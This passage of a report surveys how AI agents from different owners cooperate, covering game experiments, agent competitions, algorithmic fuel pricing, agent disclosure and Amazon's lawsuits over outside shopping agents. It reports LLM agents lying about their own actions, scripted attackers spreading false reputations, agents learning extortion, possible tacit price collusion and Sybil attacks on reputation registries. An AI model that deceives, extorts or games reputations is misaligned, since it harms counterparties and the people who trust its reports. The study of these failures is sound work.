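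Talk works so well here because an agent that expects the others to hunt the stag does best by joining them, so it gains nothing by announcing "stag" and then chasing a hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, an agent that promises to cooperate and then defects gets 5 points if the other agent believes it and cooperates. A sceptical counterparty should therefore ignore the promise. Tewolde and colleagues list non-binding talk among the mechanisms that leave defection the best move.

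Madmoun and Lahlou's second game was a ten-round public goods game in which players could also pay to punish one another. The game multiplied the group's contributions by 1.6, as in Teo's experiment. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum, but average earnings fell from 184.4 tokens to 127.5. Higher contributions increase the group's total in such a game, so the loss must have come from punishment. Madmoun and Lahlou report that agents that announced cooperative intentions became targets.

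When the pot was multiplied by 4, talk brought contributions to 100% and raised earnings slightly. But if four players share the pot equally, each contributed token returns a full token to its contributor. Players would then lose nothing by contributing, so the game would lack the incentive to hold back tokens that defines a social dilemma.

None of these agents had been told to sabotage the group. In a stag hunt that needs all four hunters, one agent that wants its rivals to lose can waste the other three's effort by lying once. Lying works less well when agents talk repeatedly, because listeners can check what they hear against experience. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, two attackers always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most of the models, the other agents still earned more than the attackers, because they noticed that the reports did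 not match what they had seen and gave the attackers less.

Lying about one's own actions did more damage. When donors could publish their own account of what they had done, cooperation fell from 69% to 0% among Qwen agents, from 94% to 15% among Llama agents and from 73% to 22% among Kimi agents. One Qwen donor reasoned that it could defect, claim to have cooperated and leave readers unsure whom to believe. The other five groups still cooperated at least 71% of the time, and DeepSeek's reasoning agents never lied.

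Even the theoretical case for gossip assumes some goodwill. In the equilibrium that Zhu and colleagues construct, a recipient gets the same payoff whether its report is honest or not. A company reviewing a competitor's agent would have a reason to lie.

### Teamwork without prior agreement

In computer science, *ad hoc teamwork* means cooperating with unfamiliar partners without any prior agreement. A footballer who joins a team of strangers can work out from their first few passes who attacks and who defends. An agent can do something similar by comparing its partners' behaviour with a list of types. Ad hoc teammates usually share a goal, so the main problem is understanding one another rather than guarding against betrayal.

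The MOASEI competition tests a neighbouring skill, adapting while the system itself changes. Patino, Billings and colleagues (2026), in *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026*, describe four tracks:

- In wildfire fighting, agents come and go while fires start and spread.
- A bonus wildfire track also changes the agents' equipment, and with it how far they can reach and how long they can keep working.
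- In cybersecurity, defenders protect a network against a changing team of attackers.
- In ride-sharing, drivers serve passengers who appear over time.

Eight teams registered in 2026, but only one, DLC, submitted a final entry, so it won the ride-sharing track unopposed. Its program planned routes across all the drivers and replanned whenever a new passenger appeared. The table compares DLC's program with simple rules that the organisers ran on the same 213 episodes. For each rule, it shows the version that delivered the most passengers.

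| Method | Passengers delivered | Average wait | Average ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DLC** | 13.6 | 24.1 | 34.9 |
| **Greedy rule** | 15.4 | 25.5 | 12.1 |
| **First come, first served** | 10.8 | 39.7 | 14.2 |
| **Random choice** | 7.4 | 31.3 | 48.6 |

The greedy rule delivered more passengers than the winner, and its passengers spent about a third as long in the car. Replanning clearly handles new tasks, but this entry gives little reason to prefer it to a much simpler method. The 2025 competition had four final entries. The best wildfire entries roughly matched the best simple rule, and the cybersecurity winner, Zana Cyber, scored well by using a weighted formula to repair machines less often and monitor them more.

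These results give little evidence about how well an agent would cooperate with agents that its designer does not control. A planner that routes every driver does not have to guess what any of them will do. Likewise, *PLATO*, a learning method for the wildfire setting, trains a single policy that all the firefighters share.

The Concordia contest came closer to testing how agents deal with unfamiliar partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, to which 25 teams submitted agents in 2024. Each team wrote the code that managed its agent's memory, prompts and calculations, and every agent ran on the same model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The agents talked to one another in five scenarios, which included haggling over fruit, organising a strike and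 negotiating an alliance between two villages.

Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers judged the agents on 14 new ones with unfamiliar participants. Copies of the submitted agent made up most of the group in "resident" scenarios and a minority in "visitor" scenarios, where they had to adapt to the others' habits, as a newcomer to an open system would. The organisers made some groups deliberately uncooperative to test whether an agent could avoid being exploited.

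The average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a "rational agent". Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The top agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion.

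Several teams said their agents had scored much higher in practice runs. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have fitted their agents too closely to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 is also a small, old model that sometimes lost track of its goal, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Training against many kinds of partner

One remedy for this kind of overfitting is to train an agent against a varied pool of partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) shows how such training can lead first to exploitation and then to cooperation.

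In the first stage, an agent plays against many fixed strategies without knowing which one it is facing. To score well, it has to work out its partner's strategy from the opening moves and adapt before the game ends. In the second stage, a new agent trains against a frozen copy of the first. The copy still adapts within each game, so the new agent can influence it and learns to extort it.

Adapting to a partner makes an agent vulnerable to extortion. Suppose an extortionist cooperates in two rounds out of three as long as its partner always cooperates, and otherwise defects for good. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a partner that complies averages 2 points a round and the extortionist about 3.7. If the game is likely to continue for long enough, an adaptive partner will comply, because mutual defection would give it only 1 point a round.

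In the third stage, two agents that have learned to extort play each other. Each tries to push the other into cooperating more. Under this pressure, both become more cooperative, within each game as they adapt to each other and across games as training changes them.

Two control experiments suggest that learning to infer the partner's strategy is essential. In one, the agents received information identifying their partner at the start, so they had nothing to infer. In the other, they trained only against another learning agent, without the varied pool. In both experiments, the agents ended up defecting against each other.

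The second stage is worrying for designers because they cannot ensure that a counterparty has had the same training as their own agent. Cooperation emerged when both sides could extort, but an adaptive agent that meets a trained extortionist may give in, like the student that kept pushing the block in Brafman and Tennenholtz's simulation.

Lessons from varied experience can also make agents less cooperative. Madmoun and Lahlou had agents play a series of short games before the ten-round public goods game, and gave them written lessons that Claude Opus 4.1 drew from each stage. These agents earned 153.6 tokens on average, compared with 211.7 for agents without this preparation. Many had concluded from the short prisoner's dilemmas that betrayal was inevitable, and one announced "preemptive defection from Round 1". Agents that played the same series but received only bland advice earned 251.1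 tokens, so the written lessons caused the drop in earnings. A company that lets its agent learn from one-off deals could make it needlessly hostile in long relationships.

### Whose agents took part

| Test | Models in a group | Who designed the agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Tewolde and colleagues** | Four developers' models, in every combination | The researchers |
| **Madmoun and Lahlou** | Four developers' models | The researchers |
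| **Zhu and colleagues** | Copies of one model, plus scripted attackers in some tests | The researchers |
| **Smith and colleagues** | One model throughout | 25 teams and the organisers |
| **Patino and colleagues** | One planner for all the drivers | One team |
| ***Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*** | Learning agents and fixed strategies | The researchers |

None of these tests combined different models with separate designers. When the models came from different companies, one research team wrote all the instructions, and when rival teams wrote the agents, every team had to use Gemma 2. None of the tests was designed to include an agent that cooperates at first and defects later. Zhu and colleagues' attackers were the closest to a hostile outsider, but they defected from the first round.

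## What deployed agents from different companies show

Since 2013, every petrol station in Germany has had to report each price change to a government office in real time, so that apps can show drivers where fuel is cheap. Economists have used the same records to see what happened when competing stations let software set their prices.

### Pricing software at petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied prices at every station in the country from January 2016 to December 2018. According to trade publications, advanced pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article with the same main title, explain that many such programs learn by trial and error. They set prices, record the sales and return more often to the prices that have worked well.

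There was no public list of stations that used the software, so the economists looked for signs of it in how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed abruptly within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the middle of 2017.

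Adopters might also have had better managers, who would have raised profits anyway. To allow for this, the economists used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted. A high share suggests that the brand's headquarters supported the software, and that support should have little to do with how well any one station is run.

In areas with two stations, the average margin (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) did not change when only one of them adopted. When both did, it was 3.2 cents a litre (about 38%) higher than in areas where neither had. Margins did not change significantly for adopters with no competitor in their postcode. In the published version, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report that margins in areas with three stations also rose only if all of them adopted. Clark and Ershov describe a later version of the test that used four signs of adoption instead of three.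 Fewer stations counted as adopters (about 20%), but margins still rose by almost 40% where all had adopted.

Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted. Around then, stations became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

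Undercutting is much less attractive when a rival responds quickly. Suppose two stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 11 cents, so each earns €550. If one cuts its price by a cent and takes half the other's customers, it earns €750 a day until the rival matches the cut. After that, each earns €500. If the rival takes a full day to react, the first station gains €200 before it starts earning €50 a day less than it did before the cut. If the rival reacts within 15 minutes, the first station gains about €2.

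The evidence fits software that has learned to expect retaliation. Better demand forecasts would not easily explain it, because they should also have helped stations without competitors. The long delay matches simulations in which pricing programs were slow to settle on stable strategies.

Other explanations remain possible, though. The study identified adopters partly by their reaction speed, so they reacted faster partly by definition. This would not explain why only their response to price cuts changed, or why margins took a year to rise. Assad and colleagues also cite theoretical work in which algorithms raise prices without colluding, for example because they make similar mistakes while experimenting.

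It is also unclear whether the rivals' programs had different designers. Harrington (2024) notes that software from one company, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany. Clark and Ershov say that the data do not show which program a station uses. If two rivals used the same supplier, its software could draw on data from both and coordinate their prices. The economists knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the software companies or petrol brands.

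Even if the programs did learn to expect retaliation, they could have done so without reasoning about later rounds. A program that has repeatedly earned less after cutting its price can just stop cutting. The stations also had no agreed last day of competition, so their prices are weak evidence of how such software would act if it knew when competition would end. A station whose owner had already decided to close it would be a better test.

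### What companies disclose about their agents

Companies publish little that would help a counterparty predict how their agents will behave. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. The table shows some of what they found.

| Finding | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| **No published results of internal safety tests** | 25 |
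| **No information on testing by third parties** | 23 |
| **No documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI** | 21 |
| **No clear statement of how the agent treats websites' access rules** | 16 |
| **Stable identifiers published so that websites can recognise the agent** | 7 |
| **Web traffic that imitates a person's browser** | 6 |

A company may have tested its agent and kept the results private, so these figures measure how much companies disclose, not how safe their agents are. The researchers invited every company to correct its entry, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

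More disclosure of the current kind would probably not show whether an agent will deliver a tenth and final shipment, because the leading AI companies' safety reports concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Only four of the agents had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the model behind it.

A counterparty that knew which model an agent runs on would know something about the agent, and few models are widely used. Apart from the leading AI companies and Chinese developers, which run their own models, most companies in the index relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. But nine of the agents let customers choose between model suppliers, so a counterparty may not be able to identify the model from the product's name.

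An agent's designer may not fully understand it either. HubSpot, a business software company, lets customers build agents that run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues observe that HubSpot cannot anticipate every way customers will use the platform, and that customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. Control over a single agent can therefore be divided among OpenAI, HubSpot and the customer, none of which sees the whole agent.

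### Many owners, few developers

When agents with different owners meet, they may still have much the same design, as they did in Anthropic's Project Deal.

Moltbook, which launched in early 2026 as a network for AI agents, raises a similar problem. Staufer and colleagues write that Moltbook and OpenClaw, a free framework for building agents, have drawn new attention to agents and the concerns about them. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenClaw appeared in January 2026 and quickly became the fastest-growing project on GitHub. Its agents could check in to flights and deal with customer-service systems.

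When two owners install the same framework and connect it to the same model, much of their agents' reasoning comes from the same source, even though the owners have separate accounts and may give different instructions. The number of accounts on a network like Moltbook is therefore a poor measure of how many independently built agents it contains. Posts are also weak evidence of cooperation, since an agent gives up nothing by writing that it values loyalty.

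The AI Village, run by an organisation called Sage, has led to some contact between agents that nobody had designed to work together. Its agents have shared an environment for more than a year. Reid and colleagues report that the village's agents, when asked to interact with agents outside it, listed themselves in public registries and created a public GitHub repository where other agents could contact them. They revised the repository's conventions after running into difficulties with outside agents. This shows that agents can work out how to communicate with strangers, but not whether they would keep an agreement that had come to work against their goals.

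Cooperation can also fail because of a simple mistake. In their summary for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second created an empty file whose name implied it held 93 contacts. The other agents concluded from the file that a real list had been corrupted, and all turned to recovering it, even though people repeatedly told them it had never existed. A client waiting for that team's work would have known only that it was late, and could have mistaken the confusion for bad faith.

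### Amazon's exclusion of outside agents

A platform can also refuse to deal with agents it does not control. Amazon has tried this with shopping agents from Perplexity, an AI search company, and from Meta.

Perplexity's agent works inside Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the shop. The National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* reports that Perplexity decided not to include a label in its web traffic that would have let Amazon detect the agent and block it.

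Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Who's Really At The Keyboard?* (2026), the injunction never took effect because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed. A federal appeals court overturned it in August. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the anti-hacking laws it cited. They left open claims based on Amazon's terms of service, and noted that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy or one whose developer's servers contacted the website directly.

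Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon then began blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, on 20 September, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. That case is still going on. Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, reported on 1 December that a federal judge had narrowed the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed.

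Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and accept a business's decision not to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. It says Meta's agent, Muse, does not identify itself, appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised parts of the shop. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment details, which are kept in secure storage. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions, and that a second agent checks whatever it sends online.

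Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep these agents out. It offers its own shopping agent, and The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* puts Amazon's expected advertising revenue for 2026 at nearly $84 billion. Much of that comes from sellers paying for better placement in search results, which matters less if software does the searching. In a column published by Mint, the economist Fiona Scott Morton says that a dominant company that acts to stop AI from eroding its position may be unlawfully maintaining a monopoly. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun writes that technology companies are bundling agents with their own platforms while restricting rivals' access, which could leave a few companies in control. The appeals court was also concerned that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects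 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon's security concerns are a good argument for requiring agents to identify themselves, but a weaker one for blocking those that do. If a shop blocks every agent that identifies itself, developers have a reason to disguise their agents, and the shop then cannot tell well-behaved agents from bad ones or keep a record of either.

Other businesses accept outside shopping agents, including Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy, according to The Daily Upside. Reid and colleagues describe a Mastercard service, launched in Australia in January 2026, that lets a cardholder authorise an agent to pay and shows the shop and both banks that an agent made the purchase. The shop can then hold someone responsible without knowing how the agent reasons.

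Neither side's case depends on whether the agents keep their agreements. The dispute shows how Amazon treats outside agents, but not how those agents would behave in a long relationship.

### Two ways to operate among strangers

A company may decide that an open environment is too risky and keep its agents out. Reid and colleagues set out two options for companies that go ahead, and these lead to very different agents.

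A company can *lock down* its agent by limiting its tools, giving it a narrow goal and making it follow fixed procedures. This suits jobs such as answering product questions or checking insurance claims. If the company's agent can approve refunds of at most $50, a customer's agent cannot get more than that from a single request, however well it plans. The customer's agent could still send many requests, so the company also needs a limit on the total.

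The main drawback is that the agent can do much less. It might have to refuse a sensible exception for a customer of ten years or pass up a deal that would benefit both sides. It gives up some of the gains from cooperation to limit what a hostile counterparty can take.

The other option is to deploy a *general-purpose agent* that follows voluntary standards along with others. It has to find counterparties that follow the same standards, verify that they do, and deal with them through infrastructure it trusts, such as registers of identities and reputations. Reid and colleagues call this "polycentric governance" because there are several independent authorities, none in charge of the others.

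Such an agent can do a much wider range of work, but its safety depends on systems that the company does not control and that are still largely immature. MIT's Project NANDA, for example, is building a registry that would rate agents on their accuracy, timeliness and record of incidents. Reid and colleagues warn that agents can manipulate these ratings if they supply the reports behind them. One agent can pose as many and vouch for itself, which they call a Sybil attack.

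An agent that betrays its partners at the end of a contract would also benefit if new identities were easy to create. It could cooperate for nine rounds, defect in the tenth and return under a new name with no bad record. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested might even have treated it better under the new name, since they cooperated more with agents that had no record than with agents that had just cooperated.

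Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each person to one root credential and linking every agent to the person or company behind it. This would make a bad reputation harder to escape, but a verified identity does not reveal what an agent plans to do in the last round. So they also advise companies to decide in advance which strangers their agents may deal with, how much they may risk and when to withdraw. A cap on the value of each deal limits the damage from a final betrayal, but it also rules out large deals with strangers who would have kept their word.
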